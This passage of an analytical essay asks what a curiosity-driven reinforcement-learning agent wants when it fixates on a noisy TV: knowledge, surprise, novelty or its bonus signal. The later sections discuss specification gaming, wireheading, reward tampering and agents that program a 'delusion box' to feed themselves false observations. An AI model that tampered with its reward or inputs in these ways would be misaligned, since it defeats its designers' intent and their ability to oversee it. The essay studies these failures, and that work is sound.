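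An agent watching the 200-pixel screen of coin tosses needs 200 bits to record each frame, one for each pixel, and it will still need 200 after years of watching. In the dark it soon needs almost none, and it can't improve on that. A room with a fixed pattern takes 200 bits a frame at first and almost none once the agent has learned the pattern, so learning saves bits only in that room. An agent rewarded for the number of bits it saves will leave both the static and the darkness, while one rewarded for prediction error will leave the darkness and stay with the static.

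Nagel concludes from the pair that curiosity is not a drive for raw information. In *Knowledge and surprise* (2023), a handout for a lecture at Oxford, she adds that a curious agent seeks information that suitably challenges its current powers. Schmidhuber says that the agent gets bored with the screen because it makes no progress there, but Nagel treats surprise as the reward, so she has to say that static isn't surprising.

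### Is static surprising?

Nagel calls static "information-rich but unsurprising" because we have no particular expectations about which pattern will come next. This looks plainly wrong if surprise is measured by a prediction-error bonus. Once the world model has learned to give every pixel even odds, each frame of the 200-pixel screen has a surprisal of 200 × 0.693, or about 138.6. No other source of black and white pixels could produce a higher average bonus once the model had learned that source's odds, because even odds maximize the average surprisal.

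The disagreement is partly over the meaning of "surprise". *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) identifies 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and sorts them into four kinds. One kind measures the mismatch between prediction and observation, and another measures how much the observer's beliefs change. Someone who sees snow that wasn't forecast may be surprised in the first sense, because the forecast was wrong, or in the second, because they now trust forecasts less.

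We can make better sense of the claim about static by separating surprisal from surprisal beyond what the agent expected. The derivation below is original here and comes from none of the works cited. Suppose the model gives each possible observation x the probability p(x). Even before it sees anything, these probabilities imply how much surprisal it should expect on average:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

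This is the entropy of the prediction. The surprisal beyond expectation is the amount by which the actual surprisal exceeds it:

−log p(x) − H

If the model is well calibrated, meaning that each observation occurs as often as the model predicts, then the average of the first term is Σ p(x) × (−log p(x)). This is H, so the average surprisal beyond expectation is H − H = 0. It is zero on every frame if the noise is fair coin tosses, because every frame is then equally improbable, but only on average if the noise is lopsided. For example, if a pixel comes up white one time in ten, the surprisal beyond expectation is 1.98 for white and −0.22 for black, and the average is 0.1 × 1.98 − 0.9 × 0.22 = 0. An agent that has studied the noise long enough to know its odds is therefore, on average, no more surprised than it expected to be, however random the noise is.

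Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) used a similar bonus based on squared errors in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*. They trained a network to predict both the next image and the variance of each pixel, then subtracted the predicted variance from the squared error. On the coin-toss screen, a fully trained network would have a squared error of 0.25 on each pixel and predict a variance of 0.25, so the bonus would be zero. They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by an identical image and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary squared-error bonus stayed much higher for the random pairs. With the variance subtracted, the two kinds of pair ended up with about the same bonus.

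### What this reading costs

Surprisal beyond expectation can also be zero when the agent still has everything to learn. Suppose the model gives every pixel even odds in a room whose pattern never changes. Its expected and actual surprisal are both 138.6, as with static, though it might learn the pattern from one look. A large excess appears only when the model makes a confident prediction that is wrong. The table includes a model that has learned the pattern and gives each correct pixel a probability of 0.99.

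| Situation | Surprisal | Expected surprisal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, after long study | 138.6 | 138.6 | 0 |
| Fixed pattern, first visit | 138.6 | 138.6 | 0 |
| Fixed pattern, learned | 2.0 | 11.2 | −9.2 |
| Learned pattern with half the pixels reversed | 461.5 | 11.2 | 450.3 |

These figures fit one part of Nagel's account. She notes that curiosity tends to peak where a subject is partly familiar, and explains that partial familiarity creates expectations that can be proved wrong. But the figures don't fit the principle she takes from Rescorla and Wagner, because the model can learn a great deal on its first visit to the room without any surprise in this sense.

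Measuring surprise by the change in the agent's beliefs would avoid this problem. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) discusses a viewer watching snow on a television. The surprisal of each frame stays high, but the change in the viewer's beliefs shrinks to nothing as the viewer comes to expect random frames. The fixed pattern, by contrast, would produce a large change on the first visit. But Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre point out that surprise in this sense results from learning and doesn't drive it, whereas Nagel's argument begins with surprises that trigger learning. The change in beliefs is also a different quantity from the maze agent's bonus.

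Other definitions take the observer's confidence into account, which sounds close to the idea that we have no particular expectations about static. The measure in *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) increases with surprisal and with the change in belief, but decreases with the observer's uncertainty about how the world works. By this measure, static becomes more surprising the longer an observer studies it, because the observer becomes more certain that each pixel is equally likely to be black or white. For a single pixel whose odds are at first completely unknown, the formula gives about 0.31 on the first look and about 1.93 after 99 whites and 99 blacks.

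Some of the animal evidence also favours plain surprisal. In an experiment Nagel describes, rhesus monkeys gave up more juice to learn the outcome of a gamble when the odds were closer to even, and expected surprisal is highest at even odds. Surprisal beyond expectation averages zero at any odds, so it can't explain the pattern if the monkeys knew the odds.

If what the monkeys wanted was knowledge of how this particular gamble had turned out, then the maze agent also gains knowledge whenever it sees which channel has come up, provided it can register the fact. It would keep getting what it wants and would not be mistaking noise for anything. If its fixation is a mistake, it must want a narrower kind of knowledge, such as knowledge of lasting patterns that would improve its predictions.

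### Chance events under the agent's control

Nagel concedes that curious agents can get stuck on coin flips or random channels that they control, and that people sometimes get stuck flipping channels or playing pointless games too. She calls such events mildly surprising. This is hard to reconcile with what she says about static, since we have no particular expectations about which side a fair coin will show.

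One of several protections she suggests is that reinforcement learning teaches agents to give up a small surprise now for larger ones later. A coin flip has no consequences, but testing an unfamiliar object lets an agent classify it and form expectations that later events may violate. General theories are an especially good source of later surprises because they can have counterexamples.

This protection works better against coins than against TVs. If the bonus is surprisal, a coin gives 0.69 per flip, and an agent in a rich environment could easily find discoveries with larger bonuses. The 200-pixel screen gives 138.6 per frame, and few places could match that for long. Looking further ahead then strengthens the screen's pull, because its bonus continues after the discoveries elsewhere run out.

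Nagel also observes that other animals usually lack easy ways to produce random outcomes. If so, they are protected by their surroundings rather than by what they want. This would explain how natural selection could have left animals with a proxy that a noisy TV would defeat, since few of their ancestors met anything like one.

Her last suggestion is that self-consciousness might keep human curiosity from dwelling on trivial chance events. Some artificial agents have a self-model that predicts when their world model will fail, and Nagel describes agents that seek out these failures to extend what they know. But a self-model can easily predict that the world model will fail on static, so predicting failure alone would send the agent to the TV. The self-model would also have to predict which failures the agent could learn from.

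### The designer's purpose and the agent's desire

The main objection to applying this view to the maze agent is that the agent has no evolutionary history. Natural selection may have given animal curiosity the function of producing knowledge, but the maze agent has only its designer's intention and its training. For the view to hold, one of these would have to make knowledge what the agent itself wants.

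Designers often want a curious agent to seek something like knowledge. Mavor-Parker and colleagues write that such an agent should seek out transitions it could learn but has not learned yet. In the same passage, they write that its goal is to choose actions that maximise prediction errors. The two statements are compatible if the first describes what designers hope to get from the agent and the second describes what they built it to do.

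A designer's intention can give a device a function. A stopped clock is still for telling the time, and a curiosity bonus may likewise be for producing knowledge even when it produces none. It is less clear that the intention can also give the agent a desire. Suppose one engineer puts a curious agent in a robot to map buildings, and another puts an exact copy in a robot to find flickering screens that need repair. Both robots end up in front of the same broken TV. If the designer's intention determines what an agent wants, the mapping robot has made a mistake and the repair robot has found what it was looking for. Yet the two run the same code, have had the same training and would behave alike in any building. They can have different functions, but it is hard to believe that they want different things when nothing in either robot registers what its engineer intended.

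A defender of the view could appeal to the history of the field instead. Researchers have tried many bonuses, kept the ones that made agents explore, and repaired or dropped the ones that led them into noise. This resembles natural selection, and it could give a bonus a function that doesn't depend on any one engineer's plans. But researchers have mostly judged bonuses by game scores, places visited and goals reached, so this history is at least as good evidence that the function is exploration or success as that it is knowledge. A bonus's function may also differ from what the agent wants, as can happen even in animals. People plausibly like sweet things because sweet foods gave their ancestors energy, but someone who knowingly chooses a diet drink isn't mistaken about what she wants.

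Training does not supply the missing desire either. In a note, Nagel suggests something like Buckner's theory of content, but correcting the agent's predictions and values would never mark its visits to the TV as a mistake. The agent puts a high value on pressing the button, and that value guides its actions and stays stable because it is accurate. By the test that credits AlphaZero with knowing the best move, the maze agent knows that the TV is the best place to collect its bonus. Nagel says that experience tends to dispel illusions about value, since an agent keeps returning to whatever it overrates and finds little reward there, but the maze agent finds the reward every time it returns to the TV.

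Nagel's own description of artificial agents also suggests that the agent's goal isn't knowledge. She writes that "reward in RL is definitive of the agent's goal" and compares reward to points for a player who cares only about the score. Taken literally, this means that the goal of an agent rewarded only for prediction error is prediction error, and that knowledge is the designer's reason for choosing that reward.

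Nagel might reply that we should describe rewards more abstractly, as she does for animals. A chimpanzee that has drunk a lot of juice may stop wanting more, so she suggests that its reward is better described as getting closer to the right level of energy or water than as juice. We could likewise describe an artificial agent's reward as gaining knowledge if its bonus disappeared once it could learn nothing more. But the maze agent's bonus continues as long as its predictions fail, even when it is learning nothing. Nagel also notes that designers can give an agent knowledge directly, as when they program in the rules of chess, which the program then uses to choose its moves. To give an agent a desire for knowledge, a designer would similarly have to build in something that responds differently to learning and to mere error. A plain prediction-error bonus doesn't do this, so there is little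 reason to say that the agent shares the desire for knowledge that its designer probably had.

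## The view that the agent wants surprise for its own sake

If an agent gets the same bonus whether or not it learns from a failed prediction, perhaps it wants its predictions to fail for the sake of surprise itself. On this view, the agent at the TV has made no mistake, because it was searching the maze for surprise and found an endless source of it. "Surprise" here means what the bonus measures, surprisal or prediction error, rather than the surprisal beyond expectation that suited Nagel's account.

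The case for this view relies on an ordinary test of which of two things somebody wants. We see which one they still pursue when they can't get both. Suppose Dana goes to the same café every morning, drinks a coffee and talks to the owner. We can't tell from these visits whether she comes for the coffee or the conversation. But if she keeps coming while the owner is on holiday, and stays away when the owner is back but the coffee machine is broken, she evidently wanted the coffee. In most of a maze, a curious agent finds surprise and knowledge in the same places, because its predictions fail where it has something to learn. When it reaches a noisy TV, it keeps watching even though the noise surprises it without teaching it anything, so by the same test it wants the surprise.

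Nagel applies similar reasoning to the white-noise screen and reaches the opposite result. In an Oxford handout, Nagel writes that a mere drive to consume information would make the screen fascinating, but takes it to be boring. The maze agent never gets bored with its TV, so the same reasoning suggests that its curiosity is the drive Nagel says animals don't have.

### Three idealised agents

Curious agents built from neural networks differ in many ways, so it is hard to trace their behaviour to what they want. Theorists have made cleaner comparisons using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which considers every computable environment it might be in and plans to get the most reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, objected that AIXI depends on a "teacher" to define its rewards,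 and proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely.

Such an agent has a set of hypotheses about how its world works. Write θ for a hypothesis, w(θ) for the weight the agent gives it, and p(e | θ) for the probability the hypothesis gives to an observation e after some action. The agent's own prediction is the weighted average:

p(e) = Σ w(θ) p(e | θ)

When the agent observes e, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply the weight of each hypothesis θ by p(e | θ) / p(e). A hypothesis gains weight if it gave e a higher probability than the average, p(e), and loses weight if the probability was lower.

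A utility function takes the place of reward. It gives each observation a number, and the agent plans its actions to make the expected total as large as possible. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three knowledge-seeking agents, which differ only in this function:

Square: u(e) = −p(e)

Shannon: u(e) = −log p(e)

Kullback–Leibler: u(e) = H(w) − H(w | e)

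Orseau introduced the Shannon agent and the Square agent in 2011. Both prefer observations they had given a low probability. The Shannon agent's utility is the surprisal bonus, and the Square agent's utility lies between −1 and 0.

The third agent comes from *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013). Its utility is its information gain, H(w) − H(w | e), where H(w) is the entropy of the agent's weights before the observation e and H(w | e) is their entropy afterwards. Entropy is high when the agent spreads its weight over many hypotheses and zero when it is certain of one, so the agent gets utility from becoming more certain about which hypothesis is true. A single observation can leave it less certain and so have negative utility, but the expected gain is never negative.

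### What noise takes away

A short derivation shows how the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents are related. Before the agent makes an observation, its expected information gain is

H(w) − Σ p(e) H(w | e)

Writing out the second entropy gives

H(w) + Σ p(e) w(θ | e) log w(θ | e)

where the sum runs over all observations and hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, p(e) w(θ | e) equals w(θ) p(e | θ), and log w(θ | e) equals log w(θ) + log p(e | θ) − log p(e). Substituting both splits the sum into three parts. The part with log w(θ) comes to −H(w), which cancels the H(w) at the front. The part with log p(e | θ) comes to minus the average entropy of the hypotheses' own predictions. The part with log p(e) comes to the entropy of the agent's prediction, H(e). The result is

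expected information gain = H(e) − Σ w(θ) H(e | θ)

The first term is the agent's expected surprisal, which the Shannon agent maximizes. The second is the average surprisal that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. The Kullback–Leibler agent maximizes the first term minus the second.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) applies the same identity to programs that choose which examples to learn from. It describes the best example as one for which the model's overall prediction is uncertain, although each hypothesis makes a confident prediction. Those predictions conflict, so the answer will show which hypotheses were wrong. With static, even the true hypothesis makes an uncertain prediction, and an agent that has found that hypothesis has no conflicting predictions left to resolve.

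If every hypothesis is deterministic, each gives every observation a probability of 0 or 1, so the second term is zero. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) notes that the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents then have the same expected utility for every plan. Nobody could tell from their choices which agent wanted surprise and which wanted knowledge.

Two coins show the difference. The first always lands the same way up, but the agent doesn't know which way and gives each side a probability of one half. The second is fair, and the agent knows it. An outcome with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms.

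| Coin and toss | Surprisal | Information gain | Square agent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed coin, first toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| Fixed coin, later tosses | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fair coin, every toss | 1 bit | 0 | −0.5 |

The first toss of the fixed coin yields one bit of surprisal and one bit of information. It removes all of the agent's uncertainty, so later tosses interest none of the three agents. The fair coin yields one bit of surprisal on every toss but no information, so a hundred tosses yield a hundred bits of surprisal. If the agents had to choose one coin for a hundred tosses, the Kullback–Leibler agent would choose the fixed coin and the other two would choose the fair one.

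Leike describes another case, in which the agent chooses between two actions. The first has a 10% chance of producing an observation that would reveal which of two hypotheses is true. The second has a 50% chance of producing an observation that both hypotheses predict. If either action fails to produce its observation, the world ends. The Shannon agent values the first action at 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so it chooses the second, from which it can learn nothing.

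Agents that want "surprise" can also want different things. Suppose a machine shows the same symbol on 75% of turns and otherwise picks one of 64 rarer symbols at random. Its expected surprisal is 2.31 bits, against 1 bit for the fair coin, so a Shannon agent that knew the odds would prefer the machine. The Square agent would also get stuck on noise, but it would prefer the coin, which gives it an expected utility of −0.5, against −0.56 for the machine.

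### "Hooked on Noise"

Aslanides's *AIXIjs* is a website with demonstrations of these agents in small grid worlds. The demonstration "Hooked on Noise" places a noisy tile near the agent's starting point. On that tile, the agent receives random observations from a set so large that each observation is less probable than anything the agent expects to find by exploring. The Square and Shannon agents go to the tile and stay there. The Kullback–Leibler agent ignores the tile and explores normally.

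The result is unsurprising, since the tile's designer built it to trap two of the agents. It is still useful because the agents have the same hypotheses, prior weights and planning method, so only the utility function can explain why they behave differently. This is probably as close as we will get to two agents with the same beliefs and different desires.

Aslanides and colleagues also ran experiments in a maze without a purpose-built trap. The maze was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles, and at each step the agent observed which neighbouring tiles were walls and how many points it had received. One tile, the dispenser, gave 100 points on 75% of steps. The knowledge-seeking agents did not value points in themselves, but had to predict them as part of their observations. Each agent planned six steps ahead, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

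In one version, the agents knew everything about the maze except which tile held the dispenser. They learned its location the first time it gave them points, and after that the only unpredictable thing was whether it would give points again. It had a 75% chance of doing so at each step, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the Shannon agent got 0.81 bits of surprisal per step on average by staying there and none on any other tile. The Square and Shannon agents both stayed. An onlooker would naturally conclude that they wanted the points, and only a test with a source of noise that gave no points would show otherwise.

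Once the Kullback–Leibler agent had nothing left to learn, it valued all its actions equally and wandered at random. In 200-step runs with the same software, it visited an average of 77% of the maze, compared with 66% for each of the others. This lead is weak evidence about what the agents want, because some of it came from random wandering and the results varied widely between runs.

In the second version, the agents were also uncertain about the layout of the maze and how many dispensers it held, so they had much more to learn, and finding one dispenser didn't settle what was on the other tiles. The Kullback–Leibler agent found the dispenser, then left it and kept exploring. After 200 steps it had visited 99% of the maze, compared with 87% for the Square agent and 73% for the Shannon agent. Poor planning may partly explain the Shannon agent's low score, since Aslanides and colleagues point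 out that their planner requires a known maximum utility, and surprisal has no upper limit.

### Telling the agent that the source is random

These comparisons work because we know what the agents believe. If we don't, an agent's lasting interest in noise might come from its beliefs instead of its desires. For example, a Kullback–Leibler agent whose hypotheses are all deterministic can't conceive of a fair coin. It assumes that the coin follows some fixed sequence of heads and tails, and for ten tosses there are 1,024 such sequences. Each toss rules out half of the remaining sequences, for an information gain of one bit, and longer sequences leave more to rule out. This agent will watch the coin as long as the Shannon agent does, even though its utility function rewards only information gain.

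One way to test this view is to tell the agent that the source is random and see whether it keeps watching. An agent that wants to learn the pattern on the screen should lose interest when it hears that there is none, while one that enjoys being unable to guess has no reason to stop.

We can calculate the effect for an idealised agent. Suppose it thinks a coin has a one-half chance of being fair and a one-quarter chance each of always landing heads or always landing tails. Before the first toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected surprisal is 1 bit. If the agent knew which kind of coin it had, the expected surprisal would be half a bit. The difference, half a bit, is the information the agent expects to gain about the coin from the toss. Whichever side comes up, the toss rules out the coin that always lands on the other side, and the agent then gives a 75% probability to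 the same side coming up again.

| What the agent knows | Expected surprisal | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| First toss, not told | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Second toss, not told | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Any toss, told that the coin is fair | 1 bit | 0 |

An agent that wants information therefore has a good reason to toss the coin a few times, to find out whether it is fair. So a first visit to a noisy TV shows little about what an agent wants, and only staying there is revealing. Telling the agent that the coin is fair removes its reason to toss it at all, but makes the coin more attractive to the Shannon agent, because it now expects 1 bit of surprise from the second toss instead of 0.81.

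The maze agent doesn't understand sentences, but its designers could give it the information by training its world model on recordings of the 200-pixel screen until the model predicted 0.5 for every pixel. If they then put the agent in the maze, the bonus at the screen would be 7.07 per visit from the start, and the agent would learn to stay. If they trained the model on recordings of a learnable room instead, the bonus there would be zero and the agent would have no reason to stay. The maze agent therefore seems to pass the test for wanting surprise.

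However, the designers may not have given the agent any information. It could predict 0.5 for every pixel because the screen is random or because it hasn't learned the pattern yet, and a plain prediction-error agent has nowhere else to record the difference. Like an agent with only deterministic hypotheses, it has no way to represent the fact that the screen is random. A fairer test would use an agent that separately estimates how much of its error will remain after learning, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent does, but whose bonus still depends on the total error. If that agent stayed at a screen it had correctly marked as unlearnable, we could no longer attribute its behavior to ignorance.

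### Novelty is a different candidate

An agent might also stay in front of a TV because it wants new things. Barto and colleagues observe that researchers often use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, though the two are very different. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of human decision-making, defines the surprise of a transition as how unexpected the next state is under the world model, given the current state and action, and the novelty of a state as how rarely it has occurred, whatever the model predicted. In that study, novelty motivated people to explore, while surprise changed how fast they learned.

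Suppose the TV has 30 channels and the button picks one at random. After 3,000 presses, the agent has seen each channel about 100 times, so none of them is novel. But the result of each press still has a surprisal of log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. An agent that wanted surprise would therefore have no reason to leave, although one that wanted novelty would have left long ago.

The reverse case, novelty without surprise, occurs in a long corridor of numbered doors. An agent that has learned the numbering can predict that door 58 will follow door 57, even though it has never seen door 58. A bonus for prediction error would therefore give it no reason to keep going, although a bonus for novelty would lead it down the whole corridor.

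Static is less useful for this comparison because 200 black or white pixels can form about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ pictures, so the agent will almost certainly never see the same one twice. If it treats each picture as a separate state, every frame is both novel and surprising, and a desire for either would keep it at the screen. But the novelty wears off within a few visits if the agent treats the screen as one place, however often the picture changes.

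The maze agent's bonus doesn't include a count of visits, so a TV with a limited number of channels would keep the agent watching long after every channel had become familiar. This is evidence that the agent wants surprise rather than novelty.

### From an ideal agent to a trained network

The idealised agents clearly seem to want surprise, but they may be a poor guide to real ones. Aslanides and colleagues stress that their algorithms are models of rational behaviour, not practical methods. A Shannon agent works out how surprising each possible future observation would be and uses the expected surprise in choosing what to do. The maze agent doesn't plan, so its policy can send it to the TV without representing surprise.

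The policy might instead have learned to approach anything that flickers. In a building where everything that flickers is also unpredictable, this would earn the same bonus as approaching unpredictable things. We could tell which it had learned by stopping all training and letting the agent choose between a screen that flickers in a pattern its world model has already learned and one that changes rarely and at random. If it went to the flickering screen, its policy would be tracking flicker. The principle used to argue that the agent wants surprise rather than knowledge would then imply that it wants flicker instead.

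A defender can reply that this experiment tests only the policy. Further training would bring the agent back to where its predictions fail, as with the screen that turned grey. So the view that the agent wants surprise is most plausible as a claim about the whole learner over time.

The noisy TV also doesn't rule out the rival view that the agent wants the bonus it gets for a failed prediction, rather than the failure itself. In front of the TV the two always come together, so the agent's staying there can't show which one it wants. To tell, we would need a case in which it could get one without the other, for example by tampering with its own inputs through what theorists call a delusion box.

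### Surprise as a poor estimate of information gain

The last objection is that the agent might want knowledge and be bad at telling when it is getting some. EPFL's *Artificial Neural Networks (Gerstner). Solutions for week 13*, a set of worked exercises from a Swiss university course, shows how close the two quantities can be. The agent in the exercise estimates probabilities by counting. Its prediction error E is 1 minus the probability it gave to what happened, and its information gain is the total change in its estimated probabilities. If it has tried the action T times before, then, leaving out a very small correction,

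information gain = 2E / (T + 1)

For a fair coin, the prediction error E stays near 0.5, while the information gain falls towards zero. It is about 0.01 after 99 tosses and 0.001 after 999. Apart from the constant 2, the two differ only because information gain is divided by a number that grows with experience. An agent that estimated its information gain but left out this division would act exactly like an agent that wanted surprise.

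Houlsby and colleagues discuss one such shortcut, maximum entropy sampling, which seeks information by choosing the measurement with the highest entropy and ignoring the second term of the identity. Statisticians proposed it for problems where the noise is equally strong everywhere, so the second term is the same for every choice and ignoring it does no harm. When some regions are noisier than others, the method keeps choosing measurements in the noisy ones. It seems natural to describe this as a bad way of seeking information rather than a good way of seeking surprise.

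But that description relies on what the statisticians were trying to do. The estimate is the agent's own mistake only if something in the agent treats it as an estimate. A different agent could learn to predict how much each visit will improve its world model, starting from the assumption that large errors lead to large improvements. It would go to the TV, find that its world model doesn't improve, lower its estimate and leave. The visit would be a mistake by that agent's own standard, and the agent would have corrected it. Nothing in the maze agent compares the bonus with the improvement it is supposed to indicate, so the maze agent never has an estimate to lower.

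An agent that wants knowledge might therefore fixate on the TV for a short time. If it never stops, that is evidence that it doesn't want knowledge, unless it is too limited to learn that its estimate is wrong. By this standard, the plain prediction-error agent is better described as wanting surprise than as wanting knowledge.

An agent that ignores noise doesn't necessarily want knowledge in the ordinary sense. Orseau and colleagues write that the Kullback–Leibler agent "does not consider noise to be information", but useless facts can attract it as strongly as useful ones, because it seeks certainty about both. In a library of books filled with random digits, the digits never change once printed, so every new page would give the agent a large information gain. It would read the whole library without learning to predict anything except what is in the books. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian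 Active Learning* (2023) raises a related problem for machine learning. Information gain about a model's parameters can differ from information gain about the things we want to predict, and to measure the second we first have to specify what those things are.

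## The view that the agent wants the bonus signal, and the charge of wireheading

At a noisy TV, a failed prediction and a large bonus always occur together, so the agent may want only the bonus. On this view, it cares about surprise only as a means to the bonus, and it watches the TV because that is the easiest way to get more.

The main argument is that training receives a single number at each step and adjusts the agent to get more of it. Rooms and screens affect training only through that number. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the consequence with a chess program that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensors to report the maximum reward all the time. They write the value of an action a to a reward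 maximiser as

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

where the sum runs over states s and rewards r, and B stands for the agent's beliefs. They contrast this with an agent that values the states themselves, through a utility function u:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) u(s)

The reward r doesn't appear in the second formula, so this agent gains nothing by altering its sensors.

The maze agent fits this view, since it can reward itself without making progress, as Burda and colleagues noted. Their game-playing agents fit it too. They learned to avoid dying, although nothing penalised death, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. But agents that wanted surprise would do the same. Only tampering that raised the bonus without any surprise could distinguish the two desires.

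### Wireheading and its relatives

The standard example of wireheading comes from experiments on rats in 1954. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts how researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a button that switched on the current. The rats pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

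In AI, people use "wireheading" to mean several things. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short reference post, distinguishes four of them. The examples in the last column apply its definitions to a curious agent.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Arranging the world so that the reward function gives a high value in a way its creators didn't intend | Changing the channel on a random TV forever |
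| Input tampering | Making the reward function see what it would see in a desirable situation | Replacing the camera's images with scrambled ones |
| Function tampering | Changing the reward function | Making every error count a thousandfold |
| Wireheading in the narrow sense | Changing the reward signal on its way to the learning algorithm | Replacing the bonus with a large number |

Wireheading, in the broad sense used here, includes tampering with the inputs, the function or the signal, because in each case the agent acts on the signal or the process that produces it. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes an agent that tampers in any of these ways as not caring about the real world, and one that games its specification as caring about it "in the wrong way". Other authors make the same main distinction under different names. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018)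 contrasts reward gaming, which exploits a mistake in the reward function, with reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward.

By this standard, noise fixation is specification gaming, not wireheading. The camera shows the screen accurately, the world model makes the best prediction it can, and the program compares the prediction with the image using the formula its designers wrote. The bonus therefore measures prediction error correctly. The designers' mistake was to use prediction error as a proxy for having something to learn. This fits Google DeepMind's (2020) definition of specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) similarly treats the noisy TV as a case where a bonus misleads the agent, because watching produces high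 prediction error but no valuable information.

An agent that changes the channel with a remote control isn't tampering with its inputs, even though it chooses what enters the bonus calculation. Every action changes what an agent sees, including walking into a new room. Suppose one robot watches static on a TV, while another damages its own camera so that it shows only static. Both get the same images and the same bonus, but only the second has tampered with its inputs, because its images no longer show what is in front of it.

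A subtler objection is that a curious agent is always changing its own reward function, because whatever it watches trains the world model, which is part of the bonus formula. However, Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the reward function to work. The designers of a curious agent intended the world model to learn from experience. The formula also soon stops changing at a noisy TV, because the world model runs out of things to learn.

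The distinction between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking matters in practice because the remedies differ. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), ordinary reward hacking calls for a better-specified reward, while wireheading calls for a different architecture. Researchers usually protect agents from noisy TVs by changing what the bonus measures, without needing to keep the agent away from its reward channel.

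### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked which idealised agents would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and its world. One part of each action affects the world as usual. The other part programs the box, which can turn the world's output into any observation the agent chooses. The box initially passes everything through unchanged.

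They considered four agents, all with unlimited computing power. The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Ring and Orseau calculate when it will do so. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even if every world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box once

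P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If the agent expects 0.5 per step without the box, it needs to be 67% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility for reaching a goal, and more for reaching it sooner. Because its goal is defined by what it observes, it programs the box to show it observations that satisfy the goal. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to show it something perfectly predictable instead of the world.

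The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as possible by some distant time. It avoids constant use of the box because it learns almost nothing from a message it wrote itself, and the box hides the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau argue informally for these results. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly.

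This agent is still vulnerable to noise. Ring and Orseau write that, in a world without randomness, it acts to "maximize the entropy of the inputs". It is similar to the Square agent, which went to the noisy tile in "Hooked on Noise" and stayed there. The prediction-seeking agent has the opposite weakness. It would leave a noisy TV, where its predictions keep failing, but it would delude itself.

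| Agent | At a noisy TV | With a delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Depends on what earns reward | Uses it |
| Prediction-seeking | Leaves | Uses it |
| Knowledge-seeking (2011) | Stays | Avoids constant use |
| Kullback–Leibler | Leaves once it has learned the odds | Probably avoids it |

Ring and Orseau did not consider the Kullback–Leibler agent, but their reasoning seems to apply to it, because an observation that the agent has fixed in advance gives it no information. Vulnerability to noise and vulnerability to self-delusion are therefore separate properties, and the fact that an agent stays at a noisy TV is not evidence that it would tamper with its reward.

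The separation depends on the box running an ordinary program, whose output an agent with unlimited computing power can predict. If the box could toss coins, the 2011 knowledge-seeking agent would find it as attractive as any other noisy TV. An ordinary program would be enough to capture the maze agent, because its world model would keep failing to predict a box that displayed the digits of π. The maze agent doesn't observe its bonus, so a box that altered only the agent's images could raise the bonus only by making its predictions fail. Raising the bonus without those failures would require changing the number directly.

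### Whether training on reward creates a desire for reward

The case for the bonus view has so far assumed that an agent trained on reward comes to pursue reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this is generally false. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Training on reward need not produce such an agent, because reward only strengthens whatever in the agent led to it. Turner suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater".

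Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the parts of the robot that recognise trash and carry it away. If the robot cares about trash and later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, so less trash would end up in the can.

Turner limits the argument to a family of learning methods that includes PPO, the algorithm Burda and colleagues used. The argument fits their agents well because their policy network worked directly from the pixels and never received the bonus as an input, so the bonus shaped the network only through training.

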